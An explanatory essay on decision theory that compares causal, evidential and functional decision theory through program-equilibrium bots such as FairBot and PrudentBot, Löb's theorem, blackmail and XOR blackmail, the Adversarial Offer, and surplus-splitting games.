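| Simultaneous game: CDT | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Simultaneous game: EDT | 1 | 2 with a copy, otherwise ? | ? | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Simultaneous game: FDT | 1 | ? | 2 with a copy, otherwise ? | 3 | 1 | 2 |
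| Second-mover game: CDT | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Second-mover game: EDT | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Second-mover game: FDT | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

In the submission game, the question marks stand for whatever program the other player submits. In the second-mover game, "FairBot" means a program that moves first and cooperates only if it can prove that the agent would answer cooperation with cooperation. The FDT agent gets 3 against CooperateBot only if it knows that CooperateBot cooperates unconditionally. If it sees cooperation but cannot tell which program it faces, it should cooperate when FairBots are more common than CooperateBots. The same condition determines whether it should submit FairBot in the submission game.

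### How mutual reading escapes an endless regress

An obvious way to predict another program is to run it. But LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues point out in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* that two programs that both try this never finish. Each runs the other, which runs the first, and so on.

One solution is to compare code without running it. In the 1980s, Howard and McAfee separately described a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit this program, both earn 2, and neither can gain by switching, because the program defects against any other. But two such programs also defect against each other if their text differs in a harmless way, such as an added comment.

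A program can also avoid an endless chain of simulations by stopping at random. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe a program that cooperates outright 1% of the time and otherwise runs its opponent and copies the result. When it plays itself, each call has a 1% chance of ending the chain, so the chain ends after about 100 calls on average. The last call returns "cooperate" and every earlier call copies it. Against DefectBot, the program still cooperates 1% of the time, so it averages 0.99, slightly less than the 1 it would get by always defecting. If the program cooperates outright with probability ε, a defector gets 3ε + (1 − ε) = 1 + 2ε against it, so at these payoffs cooperation remains the best reply as long as ε is at most one half.

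FairBot avoids both the regress and the 0.99 by trying to prove what the other program will do instead of running it. A proof can establish this without tracing every step, just as one can prove that the sum of two even numbers is even without adding any particular pair.

### Why two FairBots cooperate

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) defines FairBot using Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Because numbers can encode programs, these axioms can be used to prove facts about what programs output. FairBot looks for a proof that its opponent cooperates with FairBot. It cooperates if one exists and defects otherwise.

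Most people expect two FairBots to defect, because each searches for a proof that the other will cooperate and neither is instructed to go first. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) reports that when about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty were asked about a version of this case, some 95% expected the search to fail and the programs to defect.

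The expectation is wrong because of Löb's theorem, a result in logic. Let □X mean "X has a proof in Peano arithmetic". By the theorem, if Peano arithmetic proves □X → X ("if X has a proof, then X is true"), it also proves X. Barasz and colleagues credit an unpublished draft by Vladimir Slepnev with applying the theorem to FairBot.

Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first. Peano arithmetic can prove each of the following:

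1. □B → A, and □A → B. Each FairBot cooperates if there is a proof that the other does.
2. (□A and □B) → (A and B). This combines the two parts of line 1.
3. □(A and B) → (□A and □B). From a proof that both cooperate, one can extract a proof about each.
4. □(A and B) → (A and B). This follows from lines 2 and 3.

Line 4 has the form that Löb's theorem requires, with "A and B" in place of X. Peano arithmetic therefore proves "A and B". Each FairBot finds a proof that the other cooperates, so both cooperate.

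Critch and colleagues outline a proof that shows why Löb's theorem holds here. Let C be "both FairBots cooperate". The proof starts from a sentence Ψ that means "if Ψ has a proof, then C". Logicians have a standard method for constructing self-referring sentences like this one.

Suppose that Ψ, the sentence "if Ψ has a proof, then C", has a proof. Peano arithmetic can check any given proof, so it can also prove that Ψ has a proof. Together these two proofs yield a proof of C, which leads both FairBots to cooperate and so makes C true. This shows that if Ψ has a proof, then C is true. That statement is Ψ itself, so the reasoning has proved Ψ. Since Ψ has a proof, C is true. Because Ψ refers to its own provability, the argument doesn't have to trace one FairBot's reasoning about the other's reasoning about the first.

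No matching argument shows that the FairBots defect, because FairBot acts on proofs of cooperation and defects only when it finds none. Critch and colleagues describe the reverse, a program that cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other will defect. Two such programs with enough time to search defect against each other, even though each looks more trusting than FairBot, because a proof of mutual defection leads them both to defect. In these cases, a program's default matters less than the kind of proof that makes it depart from that default.

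### FairBots with limited time

The FairBot described so far can't be a real program, because no algorithm can decide for every statement whether it has a proof. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) studies a version that searches only proofs of up to k characters and defects if it finds no proof that its opponent cooperates. Critch and colleagues later call this program DUPOC ("defect unless proof of cooperation"), and it is also known as DupocBot.

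With a limit on length, the original theorem no longer applies, since a proof might exist but be too long to find. Critch proves a replacement. Write □ₙX for "X has a proof of at most n characters", and let p(k) be a statement about the number k. Suppose the proof system can prove, for every k,

□f(k) p(k) → p(k)

where the length limit f(k) grows fast enough as k grows. Then there is some threshold beyond which the system proves p(k) for every k. For two DupocBots, p(k) is "DupocBot with limit k cooperates with itself", and f(k) is simply k.

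The threshold exists because the search limit rises in step with k, while the proof of p(k) lengthens very slowly. The proof has a part of fixed length and a part that writes out k, which takes about as many characters as k has digits. Once k is large enough, the proof fits within the limit. Below that point, two DupocBots may well defect because their search ends before they find a proof. A limit of ten characters is too short even for a proof that DefectBot defects.

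Critch's result also covers programs that are not copies of each other. They can have different search limits and use different programming languages, as long as each cooperates when it finds a sufficiently short proof that the other cooperates, and searches longer when the other's code is longer. Critch and colleagues extend the result to programs that randomise. If each program cooperates with probability q when it proves that the other cooperates with probability at least q, the probability that both cooperate is at least 2q − 1.

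The remaining obstacle is computing time, because a program that tries every string in alphabetical order needs time that grows exponentially with the length of the proof. But the theorem holds for any search order, and if the first string tried is the right proof, both programs finish almost at once. In 2022, Critch and colleagues conjectured that a smarter search would let DupocBot cooperate with itself on an ordinary computer, and listed this as an open problem.

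### Can anyone get 3 from FairBot?

Critch thinks FairBot creates a problem for CDT. He imagines two FairBots running on separate computers in separate rooms and printing their answers at the same time. The first has found its proof before the second prints anything, so the second's answer can't affect the first's. On a purely causal view, the second FairBot would do better to print "defect" and collect 3.

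Critch replies that no opponent can defect while FairBot cooperates, because FairBot cooperates only if it has proved that its opponent cooperates. An opponent can therefore get at most 2 from FairBot, and only by cooperating. He concludes that CDT is not an adequate framework for algorithms that read each other's source code, and that such cases call for rethinking what it means for an algorithm to decide optimally.

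His claim about what is attainable is sound if the proof system proves nothing false and FairBot reads the code that actually runs. The conclusion about CDT is more disputable. A CDT agent that meets FairBot in the simultaneous game correctly expects FairBot to have foreseen its defection and to defect as well, so it doesn't expect to get 3. It compares 1 for defecting with 0 for cooperating, and defects. A causal decision theorist can accept that cooperators do better against FairBot and say, as with Newcomb's problem, that the cooperators were offered better options before they chose.

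It is also unclear whether the second FairBot in Critch's story has a choice to make. A program that printed "defect" would be a different program, and the first FairBot would have read that one instead. Whoever submits the program chooses between the two, and in the submission game CDT already recommends FairBot over DefectBot against a FairBot. Critch's argument does undermine the simpler defence that the agent should defect because a payoff of 3 is better than 2, since no agent can get 3 against FairBot.

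### What FairBot gives up, and how PrudentBot gets it back

FairBot never receives 0, the payoff for cooperating with a defector, because it cooperates only after proving that the other side will cooperate. Barasz and colleagues call such a program unexploitable, meaning that no opponent can leave it with less than the 1 it would get from mutual defection.

This protection can hurt cooperative opponents that are difficult to read. If a program would cooperate but its code is too complex for DupocBot to prove this in time, DupocBot defects and gets 3, while the other program gets 0. Critch and colleagues conjectured, but did not prove, that DupocBot does this to the program that cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect.

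FairBot easily proves that CooperateBot will cooperate, so it cooperates too and earns 2, when it could have earned 3 by defecting. Some readers may find this decent rather than wasteful, but Barasz and colleagues reply that almost anything can be a CooperateBot. Suppose you have a cold and would rather stay at home than go out and infect your friends. The cold virus could in principle mutate and put you in hospital, but it almost certainly won't. With suitable payoffs, this is a prisoner's dilemma in which the virus cooperates by not mutating and you defect by staying at home. Nobody thinks you should go out and spread the virus in return. Barasz and colleagues add that the case would be different if the virus could predict what you would do and mutated accordingly.

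Their alternative, PrudentBot, cooperates only if it can prove two things: that the other program cooperates with PrudentBot, and that the other program defects against DefectBot. CooperateBot fails the check on DefectBot, so PrudentBot defects against it. FairBot passes both. The payoffs to the program in each row are:

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
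| DefectBot | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| FairBot | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

PrudentBot needs stronger axioms to check whether its opponent defects against DefectBot. Proving that FairBot defects against DefectBot requires showing that there is no proof that DefectBot cooperates. But if Peano arithmetic contained a contradiction, it would prove everything, including that DefectBot cooperates. So for this check PrudentBot adds the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent, which Peano arithmetic cannot prove. If PrudentBot used Peano arithmetic alone for both checks, it would no longer cooperate with a copy of itself.

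Barasz and colleagues show that programs like these need something like the reference to DefectBot. Suppose a program chooses its move using only what it can prove about how its opponent plays against it. If it cooperates with FairBot, then there is a proof that FairBot cooperates with it. There is also a proof that CooperateBot cooperates with it. The program therefore can't distinguish the two opponents and must treat them alike. To tell them apart, it has to check how they play against another program.

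No program, including PrudentBot, can be the best against every opponent, because for any program X, someone can write an opponent that cooperates with every program except X. Barasz and colleagues also describe TrollBot, which cooperates only with programs it can prove cooperate with DefectBot. CooperateBot earns 2 against TrollBot, whereas FairBot and PrudentBot earn 1. Barasz and colleagues consider such opponents unlikely to arise naturally, so they regard PrudentBot as good enough in practice.

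It is less certain whether PrudentBot can run with limited time. Barasz and colleagues wrote in 2014 that bounded versions of all their programs would work with the right settings. In 2022, Critch and colleagues were not sure that existing results in logic established this, and they listed a bounded PrudentBot as an open problem. They were interested partly because PrudentBots could drive CooperateBots out of a population by defecting against them, which would leave DefectBots with fewer programs to exploit.

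Players can cooperate even if they choose different kinds of conditional cooperator. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) proves that FairBot, PrudentBot and the program that stops at random all cooperate with one another. A variant of FairBot that looks for a proof of "if I cooperate, the other cooperates" also cooperates with them. PrudentBot must be adjusted to accept proof that its opponent defects against DefectBot with high probability, rather than always, because the program that stops at random sometimes cooperates with DefectBot. The program that compares code, however, defects against all of them.

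### Does FDT imply playing like FairBot?

Barasz and colleagues say that philosophical alternatives to CDT and EDT inspired their work, and both they and LaVictoire and colleagues liken the prisoner's dilemma with exchanged code to Newcomb's problem. FairBot's cooperation also resembles an FDT agent's cooperation with its twin, since in both cases logic links the two agents' acts, rather than a signal between them.

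Even so, an FDT agent does not always act like FairBot. It defects against CooperateBot, because CooperateBot's act does not depend on what the agent's function returns. PrudentBot comes closer to FDT, but its checks are only a stand-in for testing whether the opponent's act depends on its own. Suppose a program defects if its opponent's code is DefectBot's and cooperates with everything else. The program passes both checks, so PrudentBot cooperates and earns 2. An FDT agent that understood the program would see that the program was going to cooperate anyway, and would defect and earn 3.

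This difference also affects the proof. Line 1 of the argument for two FairBots, that each cooperates if there is a proof that the other does, holds because FairBot is coded that way, but it doesn't hold for FDT agents in general. An FDT agent that finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate still has to work out whether the opponent would have cooperated if the agent's own function had returned "defect". So Löb's theorem doesn't show that two FDT agents with different code will cooperate. Showing that would require the general account of logical dependence that Yudkowsky and Soares say is missing. The same gap affects the FDT agent's 2 against FairBot in the table, because FairBot cooperates only if it can prove that the FDT agent will cooperate, and it can't prove this about a method of reasoning that nobody has fully specified.

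A CDT player has good reason to submit FairBot, so submitting FairBot does not require FDT. Conitzer and Oesterheld observe that program games avoid the question of how the agent itself should reason, because the designers do the strategic thinking beforehand. They would like to see a learning system work out for itself that it could use a conditional cooperator. Barasz and colleagues ask whether sufficiently intelligent and rational agents will cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma and answer "no, not yet", because their setting assumes a perfectly reliable exchange of source code and perhaps impractically long computations.

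### How much similarity EDT needs

An EDT agent's cooperation in the simultaneous game depends on how strongly it believes that the other side will do as it does. If it thinks the two acts will match with probability a, whichever act it chooses, then u is a and v is 1 − a. The condition u − v > 1/2 becomes

a > 3/4

The accuracy needed for cooperation depends on the payoffs. In Yudkowsky and Soares's twin dilemma, mutual cooperation is worth a million dollars and defecting adds only a thousand, so any accuracy above 50.05% is enough, as in Newcomb's problem.

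The question is remote for most people, but Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that software is routinely copied. An AI system might well face an opponent trained with the same learning algorithm on similar data, and people might have near-copies of one program act for them against each other. They also say that the philosophical literature gives little guidance on how to build an agent that follows EDT.

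An EDT agent can do badly if it wrongly believes that its opponent is similar. If it is 80% confident of a match but faces a CDT agent, it cooperates and receives 0. Reading the opponent's code would correct the mistake. But if an EDT agent reads its near-copy thoroughly enough to learn what the copy will do before making its own choice, it defects, and a copy that has reasoned the same way also defects. For mutual cooperation, an EDT agent needs to know enough about the other agent to think they are alike, without already knowing how the other agent will act.

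An FDT agent can also be wrong about its opponent, but it needs a particular kind of similarity before it cooperates. Suppose records show that charitable funds founded in the same year make the same choice 80% of the time, and nobody knows why. An EDT agent values cooperating at 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 and defecting at 3 − 1.6 = 1.4, so it cooperates. An FDT agent first has to judge why the choices match. If the funds reason in the same way, it has grounds to cooperate. If economic conditions in the founding year push funds toward the same choice regardless of how they reason, it defects. An EDT agent that already knew how those conditions had affected it might also defect, because its choice would then provide little further evidence about the other fund.

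## From which agents can a reader extract money?

The driver in the desert had a ride to sell, and the other charitable fund could contribute to causes the agent cared about. A reader with nothing to offer can still make money from an agent if she can use the way it decides against it. An agent is exploitable by such a reader if she profits from knowing how it decides and leaves it worse off, on average, than if she had never approached it.

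The table shows how much each kind of agent loses on average to each of three schemes. The termite row excludes damage that the termites would cause regardless of the agent's decision.

| Scheme | CDT agent | EDT agent | FDT agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical blackmail (the blackmailer wrongly threatens 0.09% of agents that would refuse) | $1,000 | $1,000 | $900 |
| XOR blackmail (10% chance of termites) | $0 | $900 | $0 |
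| Adversarial Offer (the seller is right 75% of the time) | $0.25 | $0 | $0 |

The blackmailer receives none of the FDT agent's $900, which is the average damage from threats she carries out by mistake.

### Mechanical blackmail

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes an AI agent that has grown rich on the stock market and a researcher who has its source code. The researcher has written a virus that, once released, will crash the market and cost each of them $150 million unless the agent wires him $100 million within 24 hours. He dislikes risk, so he will release the virus only if he is quite sure the agent will pay.

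Yudkowsky and Soares retell the story with smaller sums. A blackmailer has information that incriminates both her and the agent, and a program that will publish it, costing each of them $1,000,000. Once the program is running, she can't stop it herself, and it stops only if the agent pays $1,000. She predicts the agent perfectly and runs the program if and only if she expects the agent to pay on receiving her letter.

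A CDT agent that receives the letter reasons that the program is already running, so it pays $1,000 rather than lose $1,000,000. An EDT agent takes the letter as given, compares the same two losses and also pays. The blackmailer foresees this and threatens both agents. Either agent would have spent up to $1,000 beforehand to bind itself to refuse.

An FDT agent considers what its decision function should return on the input "blackmail letter". If the function returns "pay", the blackmailer foresees it, the letter arrives and the agent loses $1,000. If it returns "refuse", she foresees that too and never runs the program, so no letter comes. The agent therefore refuses. The same reasoning led it to pay the driver $1,000 in town, even though it could have kept the money.

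If the blackmailer has a probability e of mistakenly threatening an agent that would refuse, that agent loses e × $1,000,000 on average, while an agent that would pay loses $1,000. Refusing is better when e is below 0.1%. At the 0.09% error rate Yudkowsky and Soares use, refusing costs $900 on average. They add that an FDT agent would pay if the error rate were 0.011%, but refusing would then cost only $110. They presumably mean 0.11%, at which refusing would cost $1,100.

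More generally, suppose the blackmailer demands d, threatens harm L, and approaches payers with probability p and refusers with probability q. Refusing is better when qL < pd, or

q/p < d/L

In the hitchhiker's problem, paying was the better policy even if the driver was only slightly more likely to rescue payers than refusers. Here refusing is the better policy only if the blackmailer is over 1,000 times more likely to threaten a payer than a refuser. If she judges agents correctly 99% of the time, refusing costs $10,000 on average and paying costs $990, so an FDT agent pays her, though it would refuse the same demand from a sufficiently accurate blackmailer. Even the blackmailer with an error rate of 0.09% could collect from it by lowering her demand to $899, a tactic that also matters when agents bargain.

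A blackmailer whose predictions are good but imperfect can lose money, because she loses $1,000,000 whenever she threatens an agent who refuses to pay. At 99% accuracy, she gains an average of $990 from each payer she considers threatening and loses an average of $10,000 on each refuser, so she makes a profit on average only if more than about 91% of the agents she considers would pay.

A CDT traveller who suspected that he was the driver's simulation had a reason to pay her. The same suspicion does less against blackmail, because it protects a CDT agent only if the agent already expects to refuse. Suppose the blackmailer runs one perfect simulation of the agent opening the letter. If the agent expects to pay, both the simulation and the real agent will see a letter, so under the rule that Cooper and colleagues use, the agent assigns a credence of one half to being the simulation and one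 half to being real. Refusing saves the real agent $1,000 if this is the simulation but costs an extra $999,000 if it is not, so the agent pays. If the agent expects to refuse, it can be certain that it is the simulation, because a real refuser never gets a letter, and so it still refuses.

Advance warning may not help a CDT agent either. In Barnett's extortion case, once the blackmailer has copied the agent's code, the agent will not rewrite itself to refuse. Soares and Fallenstein, who devised the case, calculate that with the stakes they chose, the agent might pay up to $49 million to avoid the rewrite.

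*On Functional Decision Theory*, a critique by a philosopher who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal, suggests that a CDT agent can be made to refuse blackmail by changing what it wants, without changing its decision theory. If a man who follows CDT is so proud that he would rather ruin himself along with his blackmailer than give in, he will refuse, and a blackmailer who knows this will leave him alone. With the figures above, defiance would have to be worth more than $999,000 to him. He would then refuse however often the blackmailer made mistakes, even at error rates where an FDT agent would pay.

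### XOR blackmail

An EDT agent will also pay a reader who threatens nothing. Soares and Levinstein (2017), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, describe a homeowner who hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts how the homeowner would respond to a certain letter. The letter asks for $1,000 and explains that the predictor has sent it if and only if exactly one of two things is true: the house is sound and the homeowner will pay, or the house has termites and she will not. ("XOR" is short for "exclusive or", meaning one or the other but not both.)

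If the predictor is never wrong, there are four possible cases:

| | House is sound | House has termites |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that would pay | Letter arrives; loses $1,000 | No letter; loses $1,000,000 |
| Agent that would refuse | No letter; loses nothing | Letter arrives; loses $1,000,000 |

An EDT agent that has received the letter conditions on each act and decides to pay. If it pays, the house must be sound, and the agent loses $1,000. If it refuses, the house must have termites, and the agent loses $1,000,000.

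Let t be the probability of termites before any letter arrives. Then:

Expected loss of a payer = $1,000,000t + $1,000(1 − t)

Expected loss of a refuser = $1,000,000t

The payer expects to lose $1,000(1 − t) more than the refuser, because it pays for good news about a house that was already sound. If t is 10%, the payer expects to lose $100,900 and the refuser $100,000. The gap is much larger in Soares and Fallenstein's original version. There, an investing agent faces a 0.4% chance of a company scandal that would cost it $150 million, and the letter asks for $100 million. A refuser expects to lose $600,000 and a payer $100.2 million.

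The predictor doesn't have to be very accurate. With a 10% chance of termites and a predictor that is right 99% of the time, an EDT agent holding the letter puts the probability of termites at about 92% if it refuses and 0.1% if it pays. At these stakes, it would pay any predictor that was right more than about 50.14% of the time.

CDT and FDT agents both refuse. A CDT agent reasons that the termites are either there or not, and that paying won't change that. An FDT agent recognises that its decision function affects whether the letter arrives, but not whether the house has termites. As Soares and Levinstein point out, paying changes only the circumstances in which the predictor sends the letter. If both agents had termites and received a letter, they would still disagree about what would have happened had they paid. The FDT agent thinks the letter would never have come. The CDT agent thinks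 it would have come anyway, which would mean that a predictor who is never wrong had made a mistake.

Yudkowsky and Soares explain why two standard repairs to EDT fail here. The "tickle defence" holds that an agent that knows its own urges already has whatever evidence its act would provide. This can stop an EDT agent from giving up cigarettes merely because smoking is evidence of a lesion. But the letter makes paying evidence of a sound house, however well the agent knows itself. The other repair, ratification, requires an act to look best even once the agent knows that it will choose it. Paying meets this requirement, since an agent that knows it will pay believes that its house is sound and would take refusing as a sign of termites. An EDT agent refuses only if it is already certain that it will refuse and so cannot condition on paying.

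Evidential theorists can also point out that, among people who open such a letter, those who pay lose $1,000 and those who refuse lose $1,000,000. A similar comparison favours one-boxers in Newcomb's problem. The comparison is less persuasive here because payers get the letter only when their houses are sound, and refusers get it only when theirs are infested. Across all houses, including those that get no letter, refusers do better.

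Another reply is to defend the change in EDT's advice once the letter arrives. Beforehand, an EDT agent would bind itself to refuse, because its policy is no evidence about termites, but once it has the letter, its act is evidence. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, list XOR blackmail among several cases in which EDT's advice shifts like this. They think evidential theorists can justify such a shift in the transparent Newcomb problem, where seeing the boxes changes what the agent's choice is evidence for. A similar defence would make sense of paying the predictor, though the agent would still lose the money. Updateless EDT avoids the loss by keeping to the policy of refusing.

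David Lewis accused EDT of "managing the news", like an ostrich with its head in the sand. Arif Ahmed replies that the label fits only a theory that recommends tampering directly with one's beliefs, for example by taking a pill that makes everything seem fine. EDT does not recommend this. In *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (2024), Isaacs and Levinstein agree about the pill but think XOR blackmail supports Lewis's charge, and they offer a case that needs no exotic predictor.

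In one case, captors toss a coin to decide whether to torture a prisoner, who then spends two rounds in a cell. In each round a lamp shows red if he faces torture and green if he does not, with 90% accuracy. Whenever he sees red, he can pay $1 to make the lamp show red in any later round. The captors erase his memory between rounds, and he is certain that he always makes the same choice on seeing red. If he does not pay, red means a 90% chance of torture. If he pays, he sees either red twice or green and then red. If he sees red twice, the second red is rigged and gives him no evidence, so the chance of torture is still 90%. If he sees green and then red, neither light is rigged and the two cancel out, so the chance is 50%. He can't tell which sequence he is in, so his estimate falls between 50% and 90%. EDT therefore recommends paying, although paying does nothing to prevent the torture.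 This result depends on how people should form beliefs when they may have lost memories, which is disputed. On one view, which Isaacs and Levinstein discuss, paying would not lower his estimate.

### The Adversarial Offer

A CDT agent ignores the letter because it disregards correlations that its act does not cause. Oesterheld and Conitzer show how a seller can profit from this. She offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may take one or neither. Yesterday she put $3 in each box she predicted he would not buy. Both believe her prediction is right with probability 0.75.

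Let p₁ be the probability, in the CDT buyer's view before he chooses, that the seller predicted he would buy box 1, and p₂ the same for box 2. The two can't add up to more than 1, so at least one of them is a half or less. The corresponding box contains $3 with a probability of at least one half, and its expected value to him is therefore at least

0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50

He buys it. But whichever box he buys contains money only if the seller was wrong about him, so on average he gets

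0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25

An EDT buyer calculates an expected value of −$0.25 conditional on buying either box, so he buys neither. An FDT buyer reaches the same figure if the seller's forecast comes from a model of his reasoning, because a different output from his decision function would have meant a different forecast. If the seller relied instead on a gene that inclines people towards one box, and the buyer did not know which variant he had, an FDT buyer might treat the forecast as fixed and also lose an expected 25 cents.

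In Newcomb's problem, a causal theorist can say that the predictor gave two-boxers worse options. That defence is harder to make here, because the CDT buyer could have walked away with his dollar. Once he has paid, he agrees with the seller that his box is probably empty. The seller also has a financial reason to look for CDT agents, whereas Newcomb's predictor gives money away.

Oesterheld and Conitzer add a stage that turns the average loss into a certain one. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel the sale for $0.20. A CDT buyer knows on Monday that he will buy a box on Tuesday and, like an outside observer, expects to lose an average of $0.25 by doing so. He therefore pays the $0.20, although he could have refused both offers and lost nothing. An EDT agent would also pay on Monday if it expected to follow CDT on Tuesday,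 so the fault lies in the choice CDT makes on Tuesday.

The seller needs to predict a CDT buyer only slightly better than chance, though a causal theorist might object that no seller could predict him well enough. He will take one of the boxes, so guessing would make her right half the time. If she is right with probability ½ + ε, she can profit by putting between $2 and $2/(1 − 2ε) in the box she expects him to leave. At 55% accuracy, $2.10 is enough, because he expects to gain at least 5 cents but loses 5.5 cents on average. Oesterheld and Conitzer cite an online rock-paper-scissors program that by October 2020 had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds against people and won 61% more often than it lost. If the buyer is a deterministic program, a seller with its code can predict it perfectly.

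The buyer could avoid exploitation by tossing a coin that the seller can't predict, since he would then get the $3 half the time. But CDT at most makes him indifferent between tossing the coin and choosing a box himself, and if he breaks ties alphabetically he remains exploitable. The seller could also watch for a coin toss and empty both boxes if she saw one. Tossing the coin would then cause a loss, so a CDT buyer would choose a box deliberately and lose money as before.

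A CDT agent will even refuse to buy randomness that might save its life. In a case that Soares and Levinstein take from Ahmed, Death has predicted which of two cities the agent will be in tomorrow and will be waiting there. He is never wrong unless the agent pays $1 to choose its city by flipping a truly random coin. The agent values its life at $1,000. If it buys the coin, it has an even chance of survival, worth $499 after the $1 is subtracted. If it doesn't, it will certainly die. But the CDT agent treats Death's location as fixed, so at least one city always seems to offer an even chance of survival or better, worth $500 or more. It therefore declines the coin, whereas EDT and FDT agents buy it.

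Some causal theorists add to CDT the requirement that a choice be ratifiable. In the Adversarial Offer, no option meets this requirement if the buyer cannot randomise. A buyer who knew that he would take box 1 would expect to find the money in box 2, and one who knew that he would buy nothing would expect money in both. If he can randomise unpredictably, choosing each box half the time is ratifiable and makes him money. But if the seller leaves both boxes empty whenever she predicts that he will randomise, randomising is not ratifiable either.

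Choosing a policy helps only if the buyer chooses it early enough. If he decides on Monday what to do on both days, he will not pay the $0.20, since buying nothing on either day is better. But the seller has already made her prediction, so he still buys a box on Tuesday. An updateless CDT agent, which evaluates its policy from before the prediction, buys nothing. Oesterheld and Conitzer object that such advice can depend on trivial details. If the agent adopts whatever policy it would have wanted before its first decision, having to decide whether to eat a peppermint the day before Newcomb's predictor scans it could change its later choice from two boxes to one.

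They are more interested in a buyer who does not commit to a single set of probabilities. He considers one set in which box 1 is probably empty and another in which box 2 is probably empty, and judges each purchase by the set that makes it look worst. He therefore declines both boxes, but would still two-box in Newcomb's problem.

Risk aversion is a related defence. Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, discusses a similar problem, where critics say that CDT recommends a gamble when the rational choice is to play safe. Solomon argues that CDT recommends the gamble only if the agent is risk-neutral. A causal theorist can therefore either adopt a risk-averse CDT or argue that risk aversion is irrational and the gamble is right. But in the Adversarial Offer, a more accurate seller could tempt a risk-averse buyer with a larger prize. If she were right 99% of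 the time, she could put $90 in a box priced at $1 and still make 10 cents on average, while the buyer would think that at least one box gave him an even chance of $90.

Causal theorists can also accept the loss and deny that it counts against CDT. They already accept that a CDT agent would bind itself to one-box before Newcomb's predictor examines it, but would take both boxes if it first chose afterwards, because by then it can no longer causally influence their contents. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that the agent loses no such influence between Monday and Tuesday, since the seller made her prediction on Sunday. They consider the Adversarial Offer a devastating counterexample to orthodox CDT. The single-stage version is more damaging because it doesn't assume anything about how an agent's choices on different days should fit together.

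### When the blackmailer makes a mistake

An FDT agent that receives a blackmail letter knows that the blackmailer has misjudged it. It still refuses, and loses $1,000,000 when it could have lost $1,000. If a blackmailer faces 10,000 agents that pay and 10,000 that refuse, it might threaten all the payers and, by mistake, 0.09% of the refusers. The payers lose $1,000 each, or $10 million in total. The nine refusers who receive letters lose $1,000,000 each, or $9 million in total. Refusers are $100 better off on average, but each of the nine would have lost $999,000 less by paying.

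In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the referee reduces the demand to $1 and calls it insane to accept ruin rather than pay. The blackmailer is extremely reliable but has made a mistake, and the victim is certain never to face a similar choice again, so refusing sends no useful signal. The victim can no longer choose not to be blackmailed. The referee concedes that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises. Critics make the same objection to FDT with the Bomb case, where the agent's life is at stake.

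This could happen only rarely. If ruin costs $1,000,000, an FDT agent refuses a $1 demand only if the blackmailer wrongly threatens fewer than one refuser in a million. If she threatened one in 10,000, refusing would cost $100 on average, so the agent would pay the dollar. The objection therefore concerns readers so accurate that they almost never threaten a refuser, but it still applies in full to the rare refuser they do threaten.

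Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an FDT agent that has received the letter would not want to switch to CDT just this once. An agent that switches when a letter arrives will pay, so blackmailers who can read the agent would threaten it more often.

An FDT agent also has to estimate the blackmailer's error rate correctly. If it believes she wrongly threatens 0.09% of refusers when the true figure is 1%, it refuses and loses $10,000 on average instead of $1,000. CDT and EDT agents don't need this estimate, because they pay once the letter arrives, regardless of the error rate.

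## How do they divide a surplus?

The driver in the desert creates value, unlike a blackmailer, who only threatens to destroy it. The driver's price determines how she and the agent divide that value. By the formula derived earlier, a driver who is right 99% of the time could charge almost $989,900 for saving a life worth $1,000,000 before refusing became the better policy. An FDT agent that took her price as fixed would therefore give up nearly everything the rescue was worth to it. But if she sets the price by reading what the agent would pay, the price depends on the agent's policy, so the agent has a reason to refuse high prices.

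Yudkowsky (2016), in *Ultimatum Game*, gives the example of a town where the only used car for sale is worth $5,000 to its owner and $8,000 to the only buyer, so a sale creates a surplus of $3,000. If the owner is convinced that the buyer will never pay more than $5,300, she must choose between a tenth of the surplus and nothing.

Soares and Fallenstein describe a simpler game, which they credit to Slepnev. Two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number of dollars they wrote. Otherwise, neither receives anything.

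### Yielding to what one reads

Suppose a CDT agent has read the other player and knows that she will name $9. It treats her number as fixed, so it names $1, which earns it $1, because naming anything higher would earn it nothing. An EDT agent that has learned her number does the same. Both agents answer a demand of n with 10 − n. If she demanded the whole $10, they would gain nothing by yielding, so $9 is the most she can count on.

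An FDT agent facing such an opponent chooses the number its decision function returns, given that the opponent will foresee the number and adjust. Returning 5 earns $5 and returning 9 earns $9, so the agent demands $9 and leaves the opponent $1. This is not exploitation in the sense that applied to blackmail, because the opponent is still $1 better off than if the two had never met, although it gets $4 less than it would from an even split.

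The same thing happens if the players take turns. In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a split of $10, and a responder either accepts it or rejects it and leaves both with nothing. Yudkowsky compares CDT and EDT with "logical decision theory" (LDT), a family that includes FDT and updateless decision theory. CDT and EDT responders accept $1, because once the offer has been made, refusing it only loses them a dollar. An LDT proposer therefore offers them $1.

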